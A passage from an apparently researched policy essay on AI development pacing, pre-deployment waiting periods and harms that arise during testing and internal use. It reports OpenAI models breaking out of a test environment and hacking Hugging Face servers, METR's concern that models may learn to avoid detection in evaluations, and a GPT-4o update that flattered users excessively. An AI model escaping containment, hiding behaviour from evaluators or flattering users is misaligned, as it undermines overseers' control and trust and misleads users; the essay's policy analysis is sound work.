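The delays are modest because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates depend on one group's model of a process that nobody has observed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. He likes the idea of waiting periods but wants longer ones, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and an agreement with China.

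Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says he thinks the 14-day wait amounts to slowing down to 85. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, an assumption he calls optimistic, six such waits would add up to only 84 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

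These critics mainly judge the wait by how long it would postpone very powerful AI. Even if it postponed it very little, the wait could still be useful for testing. Sixty days between the end of training and a model's first use in AI research is six weeks more than Anthropic has promised, and no manager could shorten the wait to make up for a late start.

### Harm before the launch date

The most serious difference between frontier AI and the earlier programs is that an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. HealthCare.gov could not fail its customers until it opened, and an interceptor in its silo endangers almost nobody until someone relies on it.

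In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and unreleased AI models break out of testing environment*, reports that some of the models had not been released. A decision not to launch them would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

The closest parallel among the earlier cases is the Apollo 1 fire, which also happened during a test. More testing made later Apollo flights safer, but only after NASA had made the tests safer. A government that gave testers another 60 days with a powerful model would also have to pay to contain the model during that time.

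Companies also use new models in their own work before releasing them. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A hidden fault in a model could affect the design of its successors months before the model's public launch. A president's deadline could increase this risk, because a late project would have a strong reason to use its best model for AI research as early as possible.

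The most important go/no-go decision may therefore come before internal use. OpenAI now requires GPT-6 Astra and similar models to pass a behavioral evaluation first, and Anthropic has postponed full internal use of one frontier model. These checks happen out of public view, so voters and reporters would not easily notice if a government project skipped one to stay on schedule.

Even a full 90 days of testing before release would miss some dangers. METR worried that future models might behave better only because training had taught them to avoid detection. It wrote that traditional pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

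An AI model is in one respect easier to fix than a rocket, because its developer can withdraw a faulty version after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update made the model flatter users excessively. A developer can do this only while it controls every copy. If someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, other people can keep running the faulty version.
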